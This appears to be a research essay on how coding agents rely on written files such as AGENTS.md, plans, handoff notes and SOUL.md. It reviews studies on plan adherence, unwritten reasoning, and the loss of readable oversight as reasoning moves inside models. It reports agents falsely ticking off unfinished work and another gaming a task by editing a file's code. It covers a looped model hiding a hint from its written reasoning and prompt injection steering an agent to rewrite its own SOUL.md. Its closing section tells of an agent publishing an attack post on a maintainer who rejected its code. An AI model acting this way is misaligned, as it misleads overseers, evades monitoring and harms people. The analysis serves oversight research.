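Notes can change what an agent does without changing how often it succeeds. Many software projects include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that gives coding agents instructions and an overview of the code. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on the same tasks with and without such files. They used 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written their own file. Only the file changed, so this comparison is cleaner than comparisons of whole harnesses.

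Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on one set and 2 on the other, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files increased costs by 20% and 23%.

The agents did act on the files. When they had one, they ran more tests, searched and read more of the code, and used project-specific tools more. They used uv, a program for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't, though part of that difference may arise because files that mention uv come from projects that use it. Following the instructions also took more thought, and GPT-5.2 used 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens when it had a model-written file.

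Agents took about as many steps to reach a relevant file with an overview as without one, and one of the four took longer. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to instructions that the project doesn't already contain. The billing firm's restriction meets that standard, because an agent couldn't learn from the code or the invoices that the firm wants to be asked.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

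In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan for each task and then work in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in the context. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched the plan's steps in order. It allowed extra actions between steps but counted any missing or misplaced step as a failure.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Average steps in a plan | Runs that kept to the plan |
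|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a simulated home | 6.1 to 7.6 | 21.5% to 27.4% |
| Mind2Web | Tasks on real web pages | 4.8 to 5.7 | 28.2% to 44.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 4.6 to 5.6 | 12.1% to 25.4% |
| WebArena | Tasks on simulated websites | 5.1 to 6.7 | 42.2% to 67.9% |

Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. Across the three models, agents on ALFWorld followed between 36.5% and 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, at most 21.4% of plans with six or seven, and none with more than ten.

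These percentages are rough. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, and the program agreed with each of them about as much as they agreed with each other. Departing from a plan can also be sensible, since an agent that finds the mug already clean has no reason to wash it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a stricter definition that treats any omitted step as a failure of adherence, whether or not the final result suffers.

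Having a plan in the context made little difference to success. Agents with a plan completed more tasks than agents without one in six of the twelve combinations of benchmark and model, and fewer in the other six. The difference never exceeded 4.4 percentage points. The quality of a plan, as judged by another model, was also a weak predictor of success. On ALFWorld, the correlation between the two was never above 0.181.

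Results improved when the harness controlled the plan. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 48.0% of tasks when the plan was only in its context, 55.6% when the harness made it follow a fixed plan, and 63.3% when it revised the plan after each step. Running several candidate plans and keeping the best result had the highest success rate, 91.8%, but this gives the agent more attempts as well as more structure. Oota and colleagues also found that repeating the best single method three times recovered most of the advantage of choosing a different method for each task.

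In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a plan changes what an agent does, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness for repairing software. Its standard prompt contains a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a test, write a fix, and check the fix. They ran four models with this plan, with no plan, and with versions that left out a phase, added one, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps.

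Editing the plan only partly changed the models' behaviour. When the plan left out reproducing the fault, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did this less often than with no plan, but they still did it sometimes. When the plan put the fix before the test, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the fix, while Devstral-small kept writing the test first. Without any plan, all four models still followed parts of the standard plan, which they had presumably learned in training. An agent whose actions match its plan might therefore have acted the same way without it.

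All four models fixed fewer faults without the standard plan. An incomplete plan was worse than none, and GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted the final check. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because, with several of the altered plans, it began producing badly formed tool requests and many of its runs ended early. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for every model, though only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. This gives some support to recitation, in which an agent rewrites a to-do list to keep it in view, although here the harness repeated a fixed plan written by people.

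Both studies used small or older models, and today's leading models may follow plans more closely. Neither study edited plans that agents had written. Oota and colleagues studied agents' plans without editing them, while Liu and colleagues edited plans that people wrote. Gloaguen and colleagues came closer when they removed whole categories of content from model-written files and found no change in success, but an agent had written those files before the task began, as general guidance rather than as plans for that task.

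Agents also tick off items they haven't done properly, as Claude did with the feature list in Anthropic's coding harness. Ma and colleagues describe an agent that had to use the word processor to standardise a document's headings. It edited the file's underlying code instead, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. Neither account gives a frequency for such errors. An agent that reads a false tick in a later session will probably skip the work, so following the written record closely makes the result worse in this case.

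### Three tests for deliberation

An agent can depend heavily on a document without deliberating in it. The definition of explicit deliberation suggests three tests for telling the difference:

1. The text comes before the act.
2. The text weighs alternatives.
3. Changing the text changes the act.

A list of invoice numbers fails the second test no matter how much the agent relies on it, and a careful comparison of options fails the third if the agent then disregards it.

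The third test needs some care, because a document can contain both reasons and a decision. Suppose the billing agent's plan file has this entry:

```
Merge the 37 duplicates now: saves a day.
Ask the firm first: it wants a say in changes to customer records.
Decision: ask.
```

If somebody changes the last line to "merge" and the agent merges the records, the agent has followed an instruction. To find out whether the reasons matter, the tester should delete the decision and change a reason, for instance by adding that the firm has already approved the merge. An agent that deliberates should merge the records in this version and ask when the original reasons are in place. If it asks in both versions, something other than the written reasons is determining what it does. Liu and colleagues changed which steps a plan contained, so their experiment tests whether agents follow instructions.

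| Document | Before the act? | Weighs alternatives? | Does changing it change the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list | Yes for open items, no for ticks | Rarely | Partly |
| Plan file | Yes | Sometimes | Partly, and more if the harness enforces it |
| Progress log | After the work it describes, before the next session's work | Rarely | Probably a great deal after a context reset |

A to-do list usually shows only the outcome of a choice. "Import payment history" doesn't show whether the agent considered importing it later or leaving some of it out. The agent may have compared these options in its chain of thought, but then the deliberation happened there, not in the list. In most of Oota and colleagues' runs, the agent also skipped or rearranged at least one step of its plan, so writing a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it.

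A plan file has more room for alternatives, but an agent doesn't have to include them. Luo and colleagues' belief states contain something similar. In diagnosis tasks, the agent records how confident it is in different explanations, though it is weighing what is true rather than what to do. Oota and colleagues' method does compare courses of action, but only after the agent has carried out several candidate plans. The billing agent can't do this, because it would have to merge the firm's live records just to see how the result compares.

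The progress log probably has the most influence of the three documents, because an agent that starts from a fresh context has little other information to act on. In the billing case, the note from session 4 ends with "clear the duplicates, rerun the import, start item 4". Replacing "clear" with "ask about" would probably change the first thing the next session does. That session would be acting on a choice made in session 4, but it couldn't tell whether session 4 had considered the firm's wishes or overlooked them, because the note omits the alternatives and the reasons.

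## Is the pressure to write things down weakening as models improve?

Engineers add to-do lists and handoff notes to a harness to make up for a model's weaknesses, so they can remove them once a newer model no longer needs them. Engineers have already removed some of them. Models have also become much better at working out answers without writing any steps.

### Documents that newer models made unnecessary

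Engineers at Anthropic noticed that some models wrap up their work early as they approach what they take to be the end of their context window, which the engineers call "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so much that compaction alone wasn't enough, because a model that continues from a summary is still in the same session and may still rush. The engineers therefore relied on context resets, although these made the harness slower and more complicated and used extra tokens.

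Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped rushing. Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction, so no agent had to write a handoff note. Some of the agent's state still passed through text, but only in the compaction summaries.

This was the harness with a planner, a tester, and a builder that worked in rounds called sprints. The engineer first tried to simplify it by cutting many parts at once, but he couldn't match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed sprints. Given a one-line request for a music production program, it worked coherently for more than two hours without them. The tester now inspected the work at the end of the build, so the files of criteria for each sprint were no longer needed either.

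The planner stayed because without it, the builder started coding straight from the short request and produced a program with fewer features. The builder hadn't forgotten anything, but it had never worked out how much to build, so a larger context window wouldn't fix the problem. The document that defines the job therefore survived, while those that helped the model get through it disappeared.

Manus has made a similar change. By December 2025, Ji was telling other developers that constantly rewriting todo.md had used about 30% of the tokens in early versions. Caching reduces the computation needed to reread old copies of the list, but the model still has to generate each new copy. In the newer method, the main agent calls a separate planner as a tool. The planner returns the plan as structured data, and the harness puts it into the context only when the agent needs it. The agent still has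 a written plan, but the plan includes reasons only if a developer has provided a field for them.

Manus's harness also writes summaries only when dropping recoverable material doesn't free enough space. In one example, when the context passes 128,000 tokens, the harness replaces the oldest 20 turns with a structured summary and leaves the latest three unchanged. Manus's developers rewrote the harness five times in six months, and Ji attributes their largest gains to removing things.

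Neither company published scores for these changes, and Anthropic's account rests on one engineer's judgement of a few builds. The changes are still good evidence of what developers think is worth keeping. Both companies mostly removed fixes for problems within a single context window, such as the model rushing as the window fills or losing the plan among the tool results. They more often kept documents that preserve information between windows. According to Claude Code's documentation, Claude still loads its own notes at the start of a session, and Codex lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one window to the next.

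### Harder problems without written steps

Unwritten reasoning, which papers call no-CoT ("chain of thought") capability, is a model's ability to solve problems without writing intermediate steps. The better a model is at this, the less it needs text as working memory. Researchers measure it by preventing the model from writing those steps and testing how hard a problem it can still solve.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests leading models before their release, gave models mathematics problems graded by how long they would take a strong competition mathematics student. GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level with no written working, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model tested had reached about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and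 colleagues, 2026), AISI's paper on these and other tests, reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The minutes show how hard the problems are for people, but they don't measure how many dependent steps the model carried out. The model may have needed far fewer than the student if it recognised a kind of problem from its training.

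*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks and shows how uncertain such figures are. The researchers gave Astra 37 sets of tasks, including mathematics, puzzles, programming and language. They told it to answer immediately, without planning or checking, and it used no reasoning tokens. They fitted a curve relating Astra's chance of success to the time people need for a task. The model's time horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50%.

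Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, and this nearly ruined the calculation. A curve needs some failures on long tasks to show where success runs out, and the suite had too few long tasks. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers filled the gap:

| Method, using the 31 sets with short answers | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Real tasks only | 2.5 hours, with no usable upper limit |
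| Adding ten imaginary sets of 2 to 96 hours, with a score of zero on each | 19 minutes (plausible range 8 minutes to 1 hour) |
| Leaving out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered | 9 minutes |

A reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumed zeros. The researchers replied that Astra does badly even on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail at similar puzzles that take people days. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary sets, the middle estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. They settled on a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. AISI's figure for mathematics is at the top of this range, but the researchers also cite an AISI estimate of 30 minutes, so "tens of minutes" is a safer description than "40 minutes".

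A model is also wrong half the time on problems at its 50% horizon. With the same imaginary sets included, Astra's horizon for 80% success was only a minute and a half. An agent working through 600 steps needs to succeed at far more than 80% of them, so it still has good reason to write out its working on problems well below the 40-minute level.

Astra's abilities were also uneven. It followed chains of up to ten look-ups, where each entry leads to the next, with perfect accuracy. In the billing case, this resembles tracing a payment through ten corrected invoices. If the invoices were already in its context, a model like Astra could probably name the last one without writing down the others, but it would still have to write a tool request for each invoice it needed to fetch. Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics but solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKens, a related kind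 of number puzzle. People usually solve such puzzles by trying a number, following the consequences and backing out if they conflict, which takes many dependent steps.

In one small experiment, researchers ended each question with a list of numbers counting up from 1. On the mathematics problems, adding 500 numbers raised Astra's score by about 12 points, although the numbers contained no information about the problems. Extra tokens let a model do more computation, even if it only reads them. On several other tasks the numbers made no difference, and on one they made the answers worse. So part of what a model gains from a longer text may not come from reasoning in words.

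All these tests measure what Astra can do when it isn't allowed to write. In ordinary work it may write much more than it needs to out of habit, which Korbak and colleagues distinguish from necessity. The tests show a change only in how much of the writing a developer could remove without making the model fail.

### Better prediction and deeper networks

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that, in the company's own models, unwritten reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. A base model is a language model after its first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Raising that probability to one in four would lower the perplexity to 4.

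The first stage of training exists to reduce perplexity, so unwritten reasoning grows as a by-product of ordinary progress, even if no developer aims for it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence of the same strong correlation and asks every leading company to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to their unwritten reasoning, as OpenAI has done. A correlation between successive models can't establish the cause by itself, since newer models also differ in size, data and design.

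The number of layers in a model limits how many dependent steps it can compute between one written token and the next. Lower perplexity doesn't add layers, so it doesn't raise that limit. A better-trained model presumably makes fuller use of its layers, for example by doing in parallel what an older model did in sequence.

Some design changes raise the limit on the length of unwritten reasoning, and OpenAI found that certain architectural changes also improve such reasoning. A looped model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally uses them four times, which makes it as deep as an ordinary model with 192. Eight loops give it an effective depth of 384, doubling the possible length of its unwritten reasoning without adding parameters. The limit remains because the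 number of loops per token is finite and the model still has to produce a token after the last one.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether deeper loops make a model's written reasoning less informative. In five of their eight tasks, the question included the user's correct guess at the answer as a hint. They had another model check whether the written reasoning mentioned relying on the guess, and adjusted the score for questions the model would have got right without it. In the other three tasks, the hint was a condition the model should have taken into account.

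When a smaller Ouro model was told to avoid mentioning the hint, increasing its loops from four to eight lowered its score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Its score on the other five tasks stayed about the same. The model gave correct answers about as often as before, so worse performance doesn't explain the drop. In some of the answers examined, the model with eight loops treated the guess as a separate check on its result or left it out.

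Yet looped models did not score systematically lower than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The experiment measures whether a model's text mentions a given influence, which is only indirect evidence of how much the model needs to write. The clear drops came when the model was told to conceal something. Both Ouro models are also very small by current standards.

The question matters because several writers think Astra is a looped model. draganover mentions a press report saying so, while Wang and colleagues call it speculation. Wang and colleagues give two possible explanations for the reduced monitorability that OpenAI reported in Astra. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes that it has to correct in writing, or looping may let it do more computation before each token. If greater capability is the main cause, other developers' models will probably also become harder to monitor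 as they improve, but if looping is, much depends on whether those developers adopt it.

Cost also affects how much a model writes. According to the Russian business publication Инк, OpenAI found in earlier work that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, so a company that answers millions of requests may prefer the stronger model that writes less. A developer that can't afford to train the stronger model has an incentive to make up for some of the missing ability by having a smaller model write more.

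### Stored state that people can't read

Even a model that can work out a lot silently loses its activations when a new context window starts, unless the harness saves them. So far, harnesses have nearly always saved text. In AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe this reliance on text as one of the properties of current systems that make oversight possible. They warn that later systems might store memories in forms that are harder to interpret, or keep changing a model's weights between sessions.

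Codex keeps an encrypted item after compaction, which makes it less certain that today's systems store their memories in text. The item may contain sentences, which OpenAI could decrypt and read, but if it contains activations or some other numerical record, decrypting it wouldn't be enough to make it readable.

Vector memory would store lists of numbers that a model can use directly, without converting them to text. The billing agent might finish session 4 by saving a few thousand numbers that represent its understanding of the migration, which session 5 could load to continue the work. Researchers could examine the numbers with interpretability tools, which are meant to show what a model's internal states represent, but Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues consider the more advanced of these tools too immature for broad use where safety is critical. The firm's staff couldn't read the memory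 to check whether it still contained "ask before touching customer records", or type those words back in if they were missing.

Updating the weights would go further. The developer would train the model a little on what happened in session 4, and the lessons would become part of the same billions of numbers that hold its grammar and its knowledge of databases. Session 5 would then begin without a memory file. Staff could not correct a mistaken lesson by deleting a line, as they can in a progress note.

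| How session 4 passes on its state | Who can check it for the firm's restriction |
|---|---|
| A note in plain text | Anyone with access to the file |
| Encrypted text | Whoever holds the key |
| Vector memory | Researchers with interpretability tools, unreliably |
| Changed weights | Nobody directly, though people can test how the model behaves |

The bottom two rows describe possibilities that AISI's researchers foresee, not how coding agents work today. The researchers based their report on published work and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. They found more than twenty ways in which oversight could deteriorate. They also note that many of the properties oversight relies on are not routinely tracked, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. For example, a developer could change the contents of compaction items from text to numbers without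 users seeing any difference.

Experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning architectures, which would affect both reasoning and memory, will replace models that reason in text. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the report, defines these architectures as designs that let a model do all its reasoning in its internal state. Some looped models are a step in this direction, but they still have to output a token from their vocabulary after a fixed number of loops. A fully latent model could pass its internal state from one step to the next for as long as the problem required. If latent designs do replace models that reason in text, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear, according to AISI.

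The findings on cost don't clearly favour either written or latent reasoning. Companies would like to stop paying for long chains of thought, so they have a motive to move reasoning inside the model. But written reasoning has also let developers get more out of existing models, and they can read it when something goes wrong. A latent design would have to compete with both advantages.

Even a latent model, which reasons without writing text, would need to save its state when a session ended. It could save the state as numbers, or the harness could ask it for a written summary. That summary would be the only text about the job, and nobody could compare it with the reasoning that produced it.

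### Longer jobs and more agents

Models need less help with each job, but people are giving them longer jobs. Anthropic's music program took about four hours and $124 in tokens, even after the engineers removed the sprints. Whether agents write more or fewer handoff notes depends on whether jobs or context windows grow faster. The 600-step billing migration needed eleven handoffs with windows of 200,000 tokens. If windows grew fivefold, to a million tokens, and the firm then handed over all its accounting in a job of 6,000 steps of the same size, the agent would need 23 handoffs.

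Agents working in teams have another reason to write, because they can't see each other's context and have to share information through messages or files. In Anthropic's harness, the tester's reports to the builder remained useful after Opus 4.6 had made the sprints unnecessary. On the music program, the tester reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In its next round, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The builder needed both reports to fix the faults.

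Anthropic separated the builder and tester roles because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. The messages between the two therefore make up for poor judgement, and a longer memory wouldn't replace them. Better models may also reduce the need for a tester. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 could handle some tasks for which Opus 4.5 had needed a tester, but the tester still helped with tasks at the limit of Opus 4.6's ability.

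Developers at Manus keep the messages between agents as short as they can. Ji advises starting a fresh agent for each well-defined subtask and giving it only the specific instruction. An agent gets the full history only if it needs it, for example when it is looking for a bug and must know what others have already tried. Sharing a long context costs more and distracts the agent with irrelevant details. The main agent specifies the structure of the results in advance so that it can use them without further conversation.

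In the billing job, this would mean telling one agent to "find duplicate customer entries and return their identifiers". The main agent might then send those 37 identifiers to another agent and tell it to merge the entries. Both instructions cover the work clearly and completely, but the second agent would not learn that the firm wanted to be asked unless the main agent remembered to include that. Each agent may therefore read very little about the purpose of the job, even if the team writes a great deal.

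Agents currently send each other messages in text, and AISI counts these messages among the four places where people can observe what AI systems are doing. As with memory, formats that people can't read could replace the text. Two copies of one model could in principle communicate more efficiently by exchanging activations than by exchanging sentences. This would be harder for models from different companies, because each model represents information in its own way.

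### Within a step and between windows

For reasoning within a single step, the pressure to write is weakening quickly. In AISI's tests, one model raised the difficulty of the mathematics that models could solve without writing almost sevenfold, and a second group reached a broadly similar estimate for Astra using a different method. The cause appears to be better text prediction, which every developer is working towards, so the trend will probably continue with or without looped designs. Writing still makes answers more reliable and helps with problems that need many dependent steps. Choosing whether to merge the duplicates or ask the firm takes few such steps. Models that could manage six-minute mathematics without writing could probably have made that choice without writing too, though nobody has measured how well models weigh reasons this way, as AISI did for mathematics.

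There is no comparable decline in the pressure to write down state that must last from one context window to the next. An agent that runs out of room must store something, and longer jobs and larger teams increase the amount. Anthropic and Manus have cut notes their models could do without, but they still depend on plans, summaries and messages. The risk is that the stored material might stop being readable. The evidence for this so far is an encrypted item with unknown contents and some designs that experts consider possible.

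These two developments affect each other. When a model had to reason at length in writing to settle a question, the session archive would contain that reasoning even if the handoff note left it out. If a model settles the question silently, both the archive and the note contain only the outcome. If session 4 decided this way to clear the duplicates, session 5 could search the entire archive for the reason and find only the failed import, the list of 37 entries and the instruction to clear them.

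## Do the files hold the agent's values or only its tasks?

A person who opens the billing agent's files can learn that it intends to clear 37 duplicate entries. To predict what it will do if the firm doesn't reply before the deadline, they need to know which aim it puts first. Some philosophers think an agent's files can hold that information too, because the goals in the files are the agent's goals.

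### The case for taking written goals at face value

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), argue that agents built around a language model are easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI. Their argument rests on how such agents store their goals:

1. The agent has files of sentences that play the roles of its beliefs, desires and plans.
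2. The program around the model gives the sentences these roles, because it determines how the model uses them in choosing what to do.
3. People can therefore set the agent's goal by writing it down, and find out its goal by reading the file.

The argument only requires the agent to behave as though it had beliefs and desires. Its main example is the simulated town of *Generative Agents*, where each character started with a written backstory and goals. The program periodically had the model draw general conclusions about a character's values and relationships, stored these with the character's other memories, and used them all to plan the next day. One character woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking neighbours for their votes.

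Older systems had no such sentences. In one experiment, researchers tried to teach a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would write down that the red brick should go on top, and rely on the model's common sense for the rest.

To show how much this could matter, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about a 10% risk of catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI. The estimate multiplies four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that this leaves humanity permanently powerless (0.4), and that this outcome is an existential catastrophe (0.95). They divide the first and third by ten and halve the second, which gives 0.05%.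 With more modest reductions, they get 1.9%. They offer these figures as illustrations, and the result depends almost entirely on how plausible a reader finds the premises.

The second premise is already doubtful for ordinary harnesses. Oota and colleagues' agents often departed from their own written plans, so a plan in the context may not guide what the agent does.

Another objection is that the model reading the file has dispositions of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future model, "GPT-10", that has developed its own goals and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent or how the program uses them, so it has no reason to mislead anyone and can't predict what a misleading answer would achieve. They add that its weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long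 plan only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them. As a further precaution, an older model could grade each plan for danger, or the program could act only when ten copies of the model agreed.

The part about knowledge applies less well to current agents. In the simulated town, the program called the model for small separate jobs, such as scoring the importance of a memory. A current harness shows the model its tools and the results of its actions, so the model can tell that its answers drive an agent. The part about memory is stronger, since a scheme that develops from one session to the next has to leave some trace. But a fixed disposition needs no note because it is in the weights at the start of every session, and ten copies of a model would share it.

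The objection also works without any secret goal. An instruction to organise a party doesn't settle whether to exceed the budget or leave somebody out, so the model has to supply what the file omits. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a harder case, in which an agent mining the seabed, out of contact with its owners, finds an unknown intelligent creature that the mining harms. They accept that there is a real danger the agent would keep mining, though they think a person might too, and they expect its reasoning to remain readable. The written goal was to extract minerals, so unless somebody had also written a constraint that covered the creature, the decision to stop or continue would come from outside the files.

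### What instruction files contain

Data on instruction files can partly show how often people write such constraints. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 public software projects that used Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot. Two people labelled the topics in a sample of 332 files, using 16 categories, and a third settled their disagreements. On average, each file covered about six categories.

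| Category | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Details of how to write the code | 70.8% |
| Architecture of the software | 68.1% |
| Development process | 65.1% |
| Building and running the software | 63.0% |
| Overview of the system | 59.0% |
| The agent's role and behaviour, and use of other AI tools | 24.1% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

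None of the 16 categories is for priorities or reasons. The category nearest to values covers the agent's role, but its example describes a job, that of a web development expert who helps with a programming club's site. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025), an earlier study of 253 Claude Code files, found that 15.4% defined the agent's role.

The researchers sorted instructions by topic, so these shares don't measure how many files contain values. "Never delete customer data, even to meet a deadline" would probably count as security, although it also ranks one aim above another. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) groups the section headings of AGENTS.md files, which is even more likely to miss a priority inside a paragraph. It also found that the files vary widely in length, with an average of 142 lines and a standard deviation of 231. *Instruction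 Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that the large studies of CLAUDE.md files describe structure and development without testing whether agents follow the instructions.

Still, if only about one file in seven mentions security, most projects leave how an agent handles it to the model's training and whatever the agent finds in the code. The files also tend to grow. In a sample of 100 later changes, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 66 added instructions, while deletions were much rarer. Each new rule may conflict with an old one, and a list of rules doesn't settle the conflict unless somebody has ranked them.

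The study searched for three standard file names, so it left out the plans and memories that agents write for themselves. The billing agent's files show what to look for in those. A line can record a task, a fact, a limit on what the agent may do, a reason, or a priority between aims:

| Line | Kind | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| "Copy invoices, check totals" | Task | Plan file |
| "Payment import stops on 37 duplicate customer entries" | Fact | Progress note |
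| "Ask first" | Limit | Plan file |
| "It wants a say in changes to customer records" | Reason | Only in the version with options weighed |
| "If nobody replies, leave the records alone and miss the deadline" | Priority | Nowhere |

The original plan and note contain no reasons or priorities. If the firm doesn't reply for six hours, the agent can tell from the limit that it needed to ask, but not what to do next. Knowing the reason for the limit would help, since a firm that wants a say presumably still wants it when it is slow to answer, but only a stated priority would settle what the agent should do. Nothing technical prevents the files from including one, so its absence reflects what people ask agents to write.

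### Values that people write

Anthropic's work on web page design shows that written priorities can change what an agent produces. An engineer wrote four criteria covering a design's coherence, originality, technical execution and ease of use. Claude already did well on the last two, so the engineer gave more weight to the first two and penalised generic designs. Both the agent that built the pages and the agent that judged them had the criteria in their prompts. Even the first drafts, made before any feedback from the judge, were noticeably better than drafts made with no such prompt.

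Including the statement that the best designs are "museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look, which the engineer hadn't fully anticipated. The engineer presumably just wanted excellence, but perhaps the model associates the phrase with a certain kind of page. Anthropic published no counts, so this is one person's impression of the output. If it is right, readers can't always tell from a written value how an agent will respond to it.

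OpenClaw, a harness for agents that run on their owner's machine and wake on a schedule, has a file meant for values, called SOUL.md. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, while AGENTS.md holds rules and priorities. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes SOUL.md as containing "core truths, personality traits, and safety boundaries". A separate file, MEMORY.md, holds learned facts, the owner's preferences and patterns of behaviour, according to the classification in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026).

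A research agent described in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) had a SOUL.md based on OpenClaw's. The file describes the agent as curious and easily bored, and says it hates acting blindly and always wants to observe its surroundings. The last two traits are close to a priority, because they favour looking before acting whatever the task. The researchers ended the file with an instruction not to modify it.

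Training has already shaped a model's values before it reads this file. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a document about its character, known internally as the "soul doc". An OpenClaw agent that runs on Claude therefore has values from both its training and SOUL.md, and its owner can change only those in SOUL.md.

Because the file can be edited, someone can also write bad values into it. In a later reply to a critic, Kirk-Giannini restated that the claim he made with Goldstein is about people losing control of AI, not misusing it, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. *Autoreflection* (2026) warns that an outsider can plant instructions in material an agent reads and so steer it into editing its own SOUL.md. The file would then accurately record priorities that neither the owner nor the developer chose.

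### Limits that the agent records

Agents also write down people's wishes. The billing agent did this when it put "ask first" beside item 4, and OpenClaw's MEMORY.md has a place for an owner's preferences. One project in Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' sample tells agents to update the instruction file whenever they learn something that future tasks might need. In projects like that, people and agents both write the same file.

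A recorded wish can lose its wording or scope when notes pass from session to session. Even recording it accurately doesn't make it one of the agent's values. "The firm likes to be asked" is a fact about the firm, and two agents could give it very different weight. One might treat it as binding, while the other treats it as one consideration among several and usually puts the deadline first. If the note doesn't specify how much weight to give the wish, that weight has to come from the model or from another instruction.

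### Priorities that the agent writes for itself

OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to revise it. A version in use in February 2026 ended with "This file is yours to evolve" and also included an instruction to tell the user about any changes. *Agents of Chaos* confirms that agents in OpenClaw can modify their configuration. It is harder to establish whether an agent has rewritten its own priorities and then acted on them, and nobody can now reconstruct the best-known possible example.

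That month, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it in its response (Willison, 2026). The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, denied ordering or reviewing the post, and released the agent's SOUL.md.

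The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and not "stand down". Shambaugh argues in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) that these lines make the attack on him easy to understand. He also notes that the file is tame compared with the elaborate prompts people normally use to get a model to misbehave. He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

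Shambaugh doesn't divide the 75% between a file the operator wrote and a file the agent had edited. Misspellings such as "ammendment" suggest that a person wrote those lines. Other lines resemble AI writing, and the operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added. The operator also had a reason to play down their part. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely supplied several lines and the agent added or changed others. The agent wrote about the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Because it started each session afresh, it could not tell who wrote the file any better than anyone else who could read the file and its history.

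Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file prohibits the agent from being an asshole or leaking private information, and allows everything else. This puts one rule above the rest, and on an ordinary reading the attack broke it. Either the agent judged that the post was acceptable, or other lines outweighed the rule. In both cases, the file didn't settle the choice by itself. Instructions outside the file may also have mattered. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and usually answered its reports of comments with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me".

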